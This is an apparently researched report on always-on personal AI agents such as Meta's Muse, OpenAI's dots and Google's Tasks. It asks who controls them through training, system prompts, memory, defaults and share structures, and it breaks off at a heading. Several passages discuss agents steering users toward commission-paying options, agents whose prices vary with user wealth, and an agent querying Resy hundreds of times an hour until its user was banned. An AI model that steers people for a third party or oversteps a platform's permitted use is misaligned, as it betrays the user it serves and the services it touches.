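# Who controls AI assistants that are always available, and whose ends they serve

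## What an always-available AI assistant is, and what it means to control one

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers a person's questions and carries out tasks for them, usually in response to ordinary written or spoken language. The most familiar kind is the chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which replies to each message and then does nothing until the user sends another. During 2026 the largest AI companies began to offer a second kind, the personal agent, which keeps a memory of its user, works in the background and acts through the user's own accounts. It runs in a data centre, so it keeps working when the user's phone is off.

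Controlling an assistant means being able to change what it does, including which options it finds, which one it recommends, what it remembers, and what it does without asking. Several people and firms each have some of this control, and the user often has the least.

### From chatbot to personal agent

*The keys to your accounts*, in the Hindustan Times, distinguishes agents from chatbots by how they operate, what they can do and how much they remember. A chatbot waits for a question, while an agent can start work on a schedule or in response to an event. In one example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can turn a recipe video that a user saved on Instagram into a grocery list without being asked. A chatbot can explain how to rebook a hotel, but an agent can rebook it on the website, provided the user has handed over logins and card details. An agent also builds a long-running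 profile of its user, whereas a chatbot keeps a limited record of past conversations.

Small companies sold agents before 2026, including Lindy from early 2024 and Manus from early 2025. Google joined them in 2026, announcing Gemini Spark on 19 May, as Gizmodo reported. At first only paying subscribers could use it. In November Google renamed it Tasks and made it free in six countries, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*. By 3 December it had reached 190 countries and territories, though not the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria. The agent draws on past conversations, connected apps, the user's location, and websites where the user is already signed in, according to Infobae's *Google amplía el acceso a su agente de IA Gemini Tasks* (2026). In the United States it can also phone businesses and pay through Google Pay.

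Meta launched Muse on 8 September, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, an isolated computer inside Meta's cloud, with a browser. SiliconANGLE reported that Muse needs connections to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps. The user sets access for each app, and can let Muse read email but not send it. A separate program, Sentinel, checks every action bound for the internet and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user.

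OpenAI followed on 29 September with "dots", which its *ChatGPT release notes* describe as always-on agents that keep making progress between conversations, each with its own cloud computer. The cheapest plan that included one cost $100 a month until 2 December, when OpenAI extended dots to its $20 plan and to Europe. A dot can now connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, use context from earlier ChatGPT conversations and sign in to websites with saved passwords, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

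Instinct, a smaller rival that raised $350 million in 2026, keeps notes from its conversations so that users' preferences carry over to later ones. Instinct checked the restaurant-booking platform Resy hundreds of times an hour on behalf of one New York venture capitalist, whom Resy then banned.

### The devices

OpenAI has announced little about its hardware. In 2025 it bought io, the start-up of the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised a device with "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life". By late November 2026 the company had not launched it, ynet reported in *מגניבת סודות ועד איומים על ספקים*. The details come from press reports citing unnamed sources. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*, relays Bloomberg's account of a screenless home speaker with moving parts that would draw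 on information such as the user's email. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) describes an internal presentation in which the speaker watches its users and suggests, for instance, an early bedtime before a morning meeting. Reports put the launch in 2027 and the price between $200 and $400. Reports of a phone, glasses and a lamp are even more speculative.

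Meta's devices are further along. Its Muse agent already works with the company's smart glasses, and on 23 September Meta showed the Muse Charm, a gadget that hangs on a lanyard and lets people talk to the agent without unlocking a phone. The agent stays in the cloud. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026) finds the same arrangement at Meta, OpenAI and Google, so for now a device is mostly a way to reach the agent and feed it information.

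### One request, followed through

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Chicago for their sister's wedding for under $400. Shivam uses flight booking to show how many actions one permission can cover, since the agent may have to log in to an airline, make a payment and accept terms in the user's name. But many decisions about that flight are made before the request, some of them months earlier.

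The developer, the company that trains the model behind the assistant, has the earliest control over it. Training fixes the model's habits, such as whether it prefers the cheapest flight or the shortest, and whether it stops before spending money. According to The Guardian's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*, OpenAI trained an earlier agent, launched in July 2025, to confirm with the user before any irreversible action. Meta says it filters the data its model learns from and then trains the model for safety. Users have no vote in any of this and no practical way to inspect the result.

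The developer may also publish a document describing how its models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Such a document can specify whether an assistant may favour an airline that pays, and whether it must disclose this. It affects the assistant's behaviour only as far as training and enforcement implement it. Anthropic lists policy, training, testing and real-time enforcement as separate layers of its safeguards, and a rule can fail at any of them.

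Default placement means being the assistant that a phone, browser or messaging app opens unless the user changes it. The owner of the phone's software or of the app chooses the default assistant, within limits that competition authorities have begun to set. For example, Muse is available inside WhatsApp, which Meta owns.

Before the model reads a user's request, it reads its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. The operator, the company that offers the assistant to the public, writes these instructions. It may be the model's developer or a customer of the developer, such as a travel agency that rents a model. Meta has commerce partnerships with Expedia and other companies, as Tom's Guide notes in *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026). One line telling a model to search a partner's listings first would change which flights it finds. This example is hypothetical,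 but a user could not tell from the answer whether the operator had written such a line. Operators can also have people do some of the assistant's work. Meta tested a "human concierge" on half of its own employees, with contractors quietly placing some of Muse's phone calls. A Meta vice-president later conceded that starting without proper disclosure "was a miss".

To book the right weekend, the assistant needs the date of the wedding, which is probably in the user's email. The user chooses which accounts to connect, but ChatGPT's permission settings cannot override the account provider's limits or an employer's workspace policy, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. The operator decides what the assistant keeps and how much of it the user can erase. Meta lets people tell Muse to forget specific things. Users currently cannot delete a dot's individual memories and must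 delete the whole dot to clear what it has retained, Engadget reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may also share relevant parts of the conversation with that app, along with relevant memories if memory is on and the settings permit it, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. A travel app could therefore learn that this passenger is going to a sister's wedding and cannot move the date, which is useful information for a seller.

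The way an operator earns money can influence a booking well before the user pays, because it affects which flight the operator would like the user to take. A subscription gives the operator reason to keep the user content. A commission at the same rate on every airline gives it reason to complete a sale, and to prefer a more expensive one. If commissions vary between airlines, it has reason to prefer the flight that pays it most. That flight then becomes a sponsored option, meaning a product that someone has paid, or agreed to pay, to have promoted. Meta carries no advertising in Muse and says it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. However, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company is exploring commerce as a source of revenue, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Altman once suggested a 2% fee on sales made through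 an OpenAI research tool.

Finally the assistant asks for approval. All three large companies promise this step before a purchase, and it protects users against purchases they never wanted. It does much less against steering, which means moving the user toward a choice that serves someone else. The user sees one flight, or perhaps three, at a price under $400, and says yes without seeing the flights that dropped out earlier. Meta's executives also told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore asks only about the more sensitive actions, and Meta decides which those are.

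An agent can fail to book a flight even when its user and operator both want it to, because the airline must also give it access. Amazon blocked Muse from its shop on 20 September, calling it an unauthorised agent and objecting to how it handled customers' credentials. Meta disputed the security concerns.

### Whose ends

Five parties have a stake in the flight booking. The user wants a cheap seat on the right day. The developer wants people to use its model widely, and may want to use the conversation to develop its next model. Meta can use what people ask its models this way by default, though they can opt out. The operator wants a subscriber or a commission. A sponsor, here an airline or a booking site, wants the sale. The state may want records of who travels where, or may restrict what an assistant can say and do. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists compliance with legal obligations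 among the company's reasons for using personal data.

These ends overlap a good deal. An operator whose agent books bad flights will lose customers. That risk gives the operator a strong reason to prevent failures customers can notice, such as a missed connection, but only a weak reason to show them a better fare they wouldn't otherwise know about.

For each of Muse, dots and Tasks, the developer is also the operator, so one company decides on the training, the behaviour document, the system prompt, the design of the memory and how the product earns money. If that company also owns the phone software or the messaging app, it decides on placement too. Privacy International, in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, asks whether these assistants are "designed for us or to exploit us", and says the answer depends on what the firms took into account from the start.

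### Does the device matter less than the builder?

That question assumes that who builds an assistant, and to what ends, matters more than the device it runs on. The cloud arrangement supports this, since someone can reach the same Muse through a phone, a website, WhatsApp or a pair of glasses, and Meta's training and instructions shape its responses on all of them. A New Atlas writer who built a talking home assistant as a hobby came to think the speaker was "almost irrelevant" and the hard part was context, meaning which room the person is in and what they said a moment ago (*OpenAI's Jony Ive-designed AI device targets home use*).

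A device can give an AI assistant context or withhold it. Tony Fadell, a former Apple executive who helped create the iPhone, thinks OpenAI must build hardware because it "cannot get contextual information out of the phone", as Sen reports in *Why Sam Altman Needs Jony Ive to Build a Physical AI Device*. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo thinks OpenAI can deliver a comprehensive agent only if it controls the operating system as well as the hardware, according to MacRumors in *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026). Forlini and Herrera (2026) argue in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* that there is also a commercial motive, because a device locks people in and gives them a reason to use OpenAI's models even when those models are not clearly better than a rival's. If these three accounts are right, controlling the hardware gives a company strong control over data and default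 placement, but little over the other points of control.

If every effect of a device counts as an effect of its maker's intentions, no evidence could count against the claim. A defender therefore can't just reply that the phone withholds context because Apple chose that it should, so the builder's purposes still decide. It is better to vary one thing at a time. If changing the owner, the instructions or the source of payment on the same device leads the assistant to recommend different flights or give different answers, that supports the claim. If a builder moves its assistant from a phone app to a speaker with a camera, and the assistant then learns far more about people, sways them more easily or becomes much harder to leave, that counts against the claim. It also counts against the claim if assistants from quite different builders behave alike on a given phone because the phone's owner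 sets the terms for all of them.

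## Theory: why control of a trusted assistant is a form of power

Three independent arguments support the view that whoever controls a trusted assistant's training, instructions or default placement has power over its users, because they often can't easily check its answers or switch to another assistant. The first starts from a conflict of interest between the firm and the user, the second from the user's growing dependence on the assistant, and the third from the fact that a single change to an assistant alters millions of answers at once.

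Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) combine versions of all three in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who deals with both sides. They expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents", go-betweens that large companies control and design for their own benefit. Such agents would give the same few executives power over more people, in more important dealings and across a wider range of actions. This is a forecast in a position paper, based on how search engines, online shops and social networks have behaved.

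### Conflict of interest

The argument has three premises. The firm behind an assistant sometimes earns more when its user makes a worse choice. The firm can know things that the user doesn't, such as which flights the assistant left out and which airlines pay commission. And the user cannot tell from a single answer whose interests it serves. If all three hold, the firm can profit by steering its users, which gives it a standing reason to do so.

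Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a decision to another (the agent) whose conduct or ability she cannot fully observe. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) stresses that conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for such a problem. If both sides had the same information, the principal could in theory write a contract that gave the agent enough incentive to serve her, whatever the agent's own goals. The argument therefore depends mostly on what users can check.

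Users can check very little from inside one conversation, since they often cannot see the options that an agent has excluded, as *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) notes. Fluent writing makes this worse because an answer can look competent without being accurate, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) points out that the user then has to check it. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had the same worry about search engines in 1998. In a passage that Battelle (2007) reproduces, they predicted that advertising-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers" and noted that even experts find search engines very difficult to evaluate. Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which a search engine funded by phone advertisements would have had trouble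 justifying to its advertisers.

A personal agent adds a difficulty of its own, because the user hands it private information that a seller would like to have. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for an agent whose recommendations vary with its user's wealth although the user never asked for that:

E[price recommended | wealthy user] > E[price recommended | poorer user]

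The definition refers only to the system's inputs and outputs, so it can apply even if the agent has no intentions and nobody at the firm planned the result. A price gap alone is weak evidence, since richer travellers may prefer the more expensive flight. An agent that keeps recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users who have told it not to is a clearer case.

Economists have tested the usual reply, that competition and reputation keep advisers honest, in markets for credence goods. These are goods and services whose buyers cannot judge what they need, such as car repairs and medical treatment. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment in which 936 people traded in a laboratory version of such a market. Liability, a rule that the seller must solve the buyer's problem, made a crucial difference to efficiency, while letting sellers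 build up a reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices and maximized trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient.

That result weakens the general case for relying on competition, but it applies only partly to assistants. The participants had no brand worth billions of dollars to protect. A flight is also only partly a credence good, because a suspicious traveller can look up fares in another browser tab. The conflict-of-interest argument is stronger for insurance, investments or medical treatment, where customers learn much less from a quick check.

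Simulations with language models as both buyers and sellers in such a market suggest that sellers' honesty depends on their assigned goals as well as the market's rules. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), every simulated buyer entered the market once sellers were liable, but the sellers overcharged unless they were instructed to be averse to unequal outcomes. Sellers told to maximise everyone's total gains committed the least fraud when buyers could verify which treatment they had received, but overcharged under liability.

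A more pointed objection is that commissions can be good for customers. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models sellers who compete to influence advisers with hidden or disclosed payments. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* reports their conclusion that, when advisers care about their reputations, this competition can add efficiency, and that bans or compulsory disclosure may do unintended harm. Ottaviani grants that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter. The disagreement therefore depends on whether bad advice damages the adviser's reputation, which it can do only if somebody notices that the advice was bad.

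Bad advice may also be sincere. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied a large sample of Canadian advisers who traded too often, chased past returns and preferred expensive funds. The advisers made the same mistakes with their own money and earned about the same net return as their clients, roughly −3% a year, which suggests that they believed in their advice and weren't giving it just to earn commissions. An assistant may likewise recommend an expensive flight because of a habit from its training that no one chose for profit. To show steering, a researcher has to change who pays and see whether the recommendation changes.

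### When steering pays

In an invented example, a firm earns a 10% commission on flights that people book through its assistant. Two flights would suit a user, one at $600 and one at $1,350. The firm earns $60 on the cheaper flight and $135 on the more expensive one, so it gains $75 by steering the user to the more expensive one.

Let q be the chance that the user notices, and L the firm's loss when that happens. Steering pays unless

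q × L > $75.

The loss must exceed $375 to deter the firm if the chance of being noticed is 20%, and $1,500 if the chance is 5%. If the user pays $20 a month for the assistant, $375 is almost nineteen months of fees, so the risk of losing that customer deters the firm only if the customer would otherwise have stayed longer than that.

The user pays $750 more so that the firm can earn $75. A user who understood this would be much better off paying the firm $75 directly for an honest recommendation. But retail finance customers commonly pay for advice indirectly, through commissions, as *How (not) to Pay for Advice* describes. It quotes a 2009 US Treasury report, according to which consumers may "reasonably but mistakenly" rely on advisers with a conflict of interest.

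Most of what the model omits gives the firm more reason to be honest. L covers only one customer, but a newspaper story about steering could drive away many. A regulator could impose a fine, and a legal duty of loyalty would make steering unlawful. A rival could win customers by recommending the $600 flight, if they learned of the difference. Some users would also refuse to pay $1,350 and book nothing, which would cost the firm its $60. But with no other penalty, the firm would still earn more by steering if more than 44% of users accepted.

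One omission has the opposite effect. The model gives every user the same chance of noticing, but an assistant's stored history can show which users compare prices and which never do. A firm could steer only the people least likely to notice, for whom q would be far lower than the average for all users.

### Dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the classic account of power as dependence, treats power as a property of a relationship rather than of a person. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B values what A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

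For assistants, the argument is that people value what their assistant does and would find it hard to get the same service elsewhere, so the firm that controls it can get them to accept things they would otherwise resist, such as a higher price or weaker privacy. Emerson defines power as a potential that shows only when the stronger party demands something the weaker one doesn't want. A firm may therefore have great power over its users without ever having abused them.

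The firm also depends on its users, but a firm with hundreds of millions of users depends very little on any one of them. In Emerson's terms, the firm's advantage is the difference between a user's dependence on the firm and the firm's dependence on that user. Users can reduce this advantage by caring less about the service, finding other sources of it, giving the firm more reason to value them, or acting together so that the firm cannot simply replace them.

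An assistant is harder to replace than a search engine mostly because it remembers the user. Kapoor and colleagues expect that an agent will learn so much over years of use that a new one will seem much worse, even if the underlying model is just as good. *The Memory Wars* (2025) compares leaving such an assistant to a "cognitive amputation", though this is a metaphor and not a measured effect. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) summarises research from the 1980s and 1990s on switching costs, in which firms first invest in winning customers and later "harvest" those who would find it hard to leave. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), the stored memory that ties a user to one provider can grow even as the price of running models falls.

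Memory could also give a firm leverage in a dispute. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, imagine a customer who contests a refused loan. The provider quotes archived conversations, and the customer has no comparable record. They think this imbalance exists even when the firm is benevolent, because people may censor themselves once they know the assistant remembers everything. They propose hypotheses but don't test them. They also predict that the effects weaken where users can see and delete what the system stores, and where the law protects data portability (the right to take one's data to another provider).

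There is a strong case that AI will reduce this kind of dependence. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that lock-in that consists only of the work of switching disappears once an AI system can do that work. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) likewise predicts that agents will make it easier to change services or use several at once. A user could ask an old assistant to write down everything it knows about them, give the file to a new one, and let the new one read the same email account. This should work well for facts such as birthdays, allergies and seat preferences, but less well for habits the user has never put into words. It fails if the old provider won't export its records or the company behind a connected account blocks the new agent, as Amazon did to Muse.

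People may also depend on an assistant just because it serves them well. As an assistant improves, it becomes harder to give up, but its users are also better off. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the large platforms' data, computing power, engineers and security practices may make their agents more convenient than independent ones, and that hundreds of millions of people already choose platform chatbots even though alternatives exist.

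Concentration alone doesn't establish harm. Marciniak (2026) makes this point in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, an analysis of human rights in the European Union, and credits large firms with reliable services and wide access to sophisticated tools. He considers the risk greatest when four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, they cannot easily replace the provider, its decisions are opaque, and they have no effective way to have them reviewed. An agent that handles someone's job applications and benefit claims may meet all four, while one that books holidays barely meets the first.

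### From mainframes to personal computers

In the mainframe era, people worked at terminals that relied entirely on a large central machine, until the personal computer put processing power on their desks. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, expects AI to decentralise in a similar way. Phones and laptops now have chips that can run AI models, small models are improving, and a device can search its owner's files without sending them to a data centre. People would then shape their own assistants, their data would stay with them, and assistants would differ more from one another. He accepts that the core models will still be trained centrally.

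History only partly supports him, because computers spread to individuals but control over the software that ran them did not. A US court found in April 2000 that Microsoft held more than 95% of the worldwide market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs, according to the text in Scoop's *Microsoft Court Ruling*. Most programs ran on Windows, so buyers wanted Windows, and the court found that this barrier to competitors would protect Microsoft even if it kept its prices well above the competitive level for a long time. Kapoor and colleagues see the same pattern with online bulletin boards and the open internet, where each move toward decentralisation gave way to new central powers.

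Still, the PC let its owner write a document or run a program without asking a mainframe operator, and Microsoft did not choose what went into each spreadsheet. The equivalent today would be an open-weight model on the user's own machine, with instructions and a memory that the user can read and change. That would remove much of the dependence that comes from memory, but not the habits the model learned in training. An assistant that still called on a company's model would also remain exposed to that company's decisions. When OpenAI changed how developers could reach its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

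Because Muse, dots and Tasks run in the cloud, the phone or pendant used to reach them is for now more like a mainframe terminal than a PC. Running an assistant on the device changes who has power only if control of its memory and instructions also changes hands.

### Correlation

A thousand human travel agents may each favour some airline, but not all the same one, so their biases partly cancel across the market. An assistant with a million customers has one model and usually one set of instructions, so a change to either can push a million answers in the same direction. Control over one assistant therefore gives more influence over the market than control over any one human adviser.

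A standard formula shows how much shared error matters. Suppose n advisers are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they move together exactly. Averaging their advice is then as good as averaging the advice of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent advisers. With a thousand advisers and a correlation of 1, that comes to a single adviser. With a correlation of only 0.2, it comes to about five.

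So human advice is less diverse than the number of advisers suggests. The Canadian financial advisers shared many mistakes, which therefore did not cancel out. They also had individual leanings. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, found that an adviser's own portfolio was a good predictor of the client's, even after controlling for the client's characteristics. This evidence only barely supports the claim that human biases "partly" cancel. The better contrast with AI assistants is that an operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, whereas nobody can change the beliefs of every Canadian adviser in an afternoon.

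Users could protect themselves by asking several assistants if different firms' models made different mistakes. But in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that, across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Consulting all three would, by the formula above, be about as useful as consulting 1.2 independent forecasters.

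These figures probably overstate the problem. Spiro measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. His comparison with human forecasters is also loose, because the range of 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for them comes from other research. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, similarly point out that models may agree on multiple-choice tests simply because they all get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent excess agreement vanished, and some of it reversed. But they also showed that this correction can mistake a shared bias for a hard question if all the models in a sample are alike, and they could not tell which explanation was right for the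 main set of commercial models.

There is also no good evidence so far that the models' errors spread to people. Spiro compared human forecasts on 179 questions before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found no detectable shift toward the models' predictions beyond what new information explained. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed, and the forecasters were experts who outperformed the models.

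A user's ability to detect steering by comparing assistants depends more on whether the firms behind them have the same incentives than on whether their models make the same mistakes. If two firms earn commission from different airlines, asking both assistants will tend to expose the bias. But if both firms earn a percentage of the fare, both have reason to favour more expensive flights, and their assistants' agreement may falsely reassure the user.

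Errors that no firm chose also influence people, though nobody directs that influence. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some AI systems as centres of power in their own right, alongside people, states and enterprises. This is a claim about how the systems function, and the paper doesn't attribute personhood to them. A firm can fail to control its own assistant, but a firm that can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or switch it off still has a power over the assistant that users lack.

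Scale also has benefits. A firm can correct a dangerous piece of medical advice for every user at once, which no one could do for a profession of human advisers. Uniform steering is easier to catch than scattered steering. If a firm steers a million bookings, and one user in 100,000 notices and complains, it should expect ten similar complaints. One case looks like a mistake, but ten may lead a journalist or regulator to run a test. A careful firm could lower that risk by steering fewer people, but it would earn less.

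## Company documents: who holds the votes and who writes the assistant's rules

A company that can retrain an assistant or switch it off is itself controlled by someone. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive's staff train the model and write its rules. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces this chain at Anthropic and points out that a customer could buy shares in the company as well as a subscription and still have almost no say.

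Company filings show who could decide, for example, whether an assistant may rank airlines that pay commission above those that don't. At Meta or SpaceX, one man could make that decision. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a body with a public mission could, at least on paper, replace directors who chose badly.

### Shares with unequal votes

Technology founders often keep control of a company after selling most of it, because their shares carry more votes than other people's. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 14 of them, each with ten votes, and the public owns the other 86, each with one. The founder then has 140 of the 226 votes, or about 62%. In general, a founder who owns a fraction s of the shares has

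10s / (1 + 9s)

of the votes, which is a majority whenever s is above one eleventh, or about 9%.

Meta comes close to this example. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, held about 61% of the votes with 13% to 14% of the shares, so the other shareholders could not pass a resolution he opposed, even if they all voted together. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

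At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a little over half of the votes at the end of 2024. Neither is chief executive, but if they agree, they can decide who sits on the board, which appoints the chief executive. Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes, so it can pay staff in shares without weakening the founders' control.

SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which merged with his AI company xAI. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it filed to go public on 20 May 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). He had 12.3% of the Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Each new Class A share sold to the public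 would slightly dilute his 85.1% share of the votes. But Class B shareholders elect a majority of the directors by themselves, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, so Musk would keep control of the board despite the dilution.

Concentrated votes may sometimes help users, because a founder who cannot be outvoted can turn down a commission that other shareholders would want to take. But those shareholders also cannot stop him if he wants to take it. Investors have not obviously suffered from this arrangement. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on US technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. However, steering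 users toward products that pay a commission can be profitable, so good returns are not evidence that a company treats its users well.

### Anthropic: one share for the founders, one for a trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its November flotation, sets out five classes of shares. Class A shares, the ones offered to the public, have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the general votes. A single Class F share, which has no financial value, carries the other 50.1%. It belongs to a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic warns investors that Class A shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

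The founders also own Class A shares, which the prospectus projected would give each of them 1.6% of the total votes after the flotation, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. For the seven founders together, that would add about 11 percentage points. If they all voted the same way, they would have roughly 61% of the general votes, about as much as Zuckerberg held at Meta.

With ordinary ten-vote shares, the founders' voting power would have depended on how much equity they kept. If the founder in the earlier example gave away 80% of a 14% stake, and the donated shares dropped to one vote each, that founder would keep only about 22% of the votes. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the Class F share will still carry 50.1% of the votes after they do.

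No single founder controls that share. A majority of the seven decides how to vote it, so four people who agree can outvote every other shareholder. If the founders cannot reach a majority, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. After that, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

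But the founders' votes elect only a minority of the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, holds a single Class T share and can elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic (2026) said the trustees hold no equity in the company. They choose their own successors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management and cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to act through the directors it elects, replacing them if necessary.

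The trust was slow to use this power. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates its first majority on the board to 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its directors resigned in May, and the trust had still not filled the seat by 7 October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with Dario Amodei entitled to break most ties. Between April and October, the trust had a working majority for less than two months. The majority described in the S-1 is of *authorised* seats, so the trust can lose its working majority when one of its seats is empty.

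The trust's independence also depends on who can override it. In the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend its terms without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew over time, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that an unpublished agreement could easily leave the trust powerless in practice, even if nobody meant to sabotage it.

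Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks an investor override makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear removal "can't go too far". He said this to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, before Anthropic published its plans for the flotation. His argument is about protecting investors. A user might draw the opposite lesson, that the same fear would keep trustees from going far to defend users against investors.

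Anthropic has since filed the trust and founder agreements publicly (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees vote through Class E shares, which they lose if they join a rival. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees have to worry most about the people who build the assistant. Some of them may care about its honesty more than outside investors do, but employees also own a lot of stock.

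Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety or consumer protection, though they can take advice on both.

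Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This structure gives directors legal protection for turning down a profitable deal, and Anthropic warns investors that it may do so. But users have no right to make directors turn one down, because Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over how directors balance these interests.

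### OpenAI: a foundation that appoints the board

OpenAI has also been a public benefit corporation since a restructuring in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors, though it owned only about 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. On paper, the foundation has stronger powers than Anthropic's trust, which shares the election of directors with others.

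Fried doubts that the separation is real. Nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board, and he told Gioino that Altman had picked the current board himself. If so, Altman chose the people who have the power to dismiss him. Fried also expects that if the structure gets in the way of going public, OpenAI will ask the state attorneys general who approved the restructuring to change its terms. He gives less weight to another complaint, that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the attorneys general still require the foundation to attend to safety.

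The committee's veto would do little about a biased flight recommendation, because it covers safety and security, and a commission paid by an airline would hardly count as a matter of either. The foundation would have to object through its choice of directors.

### When mission guardians have used their power

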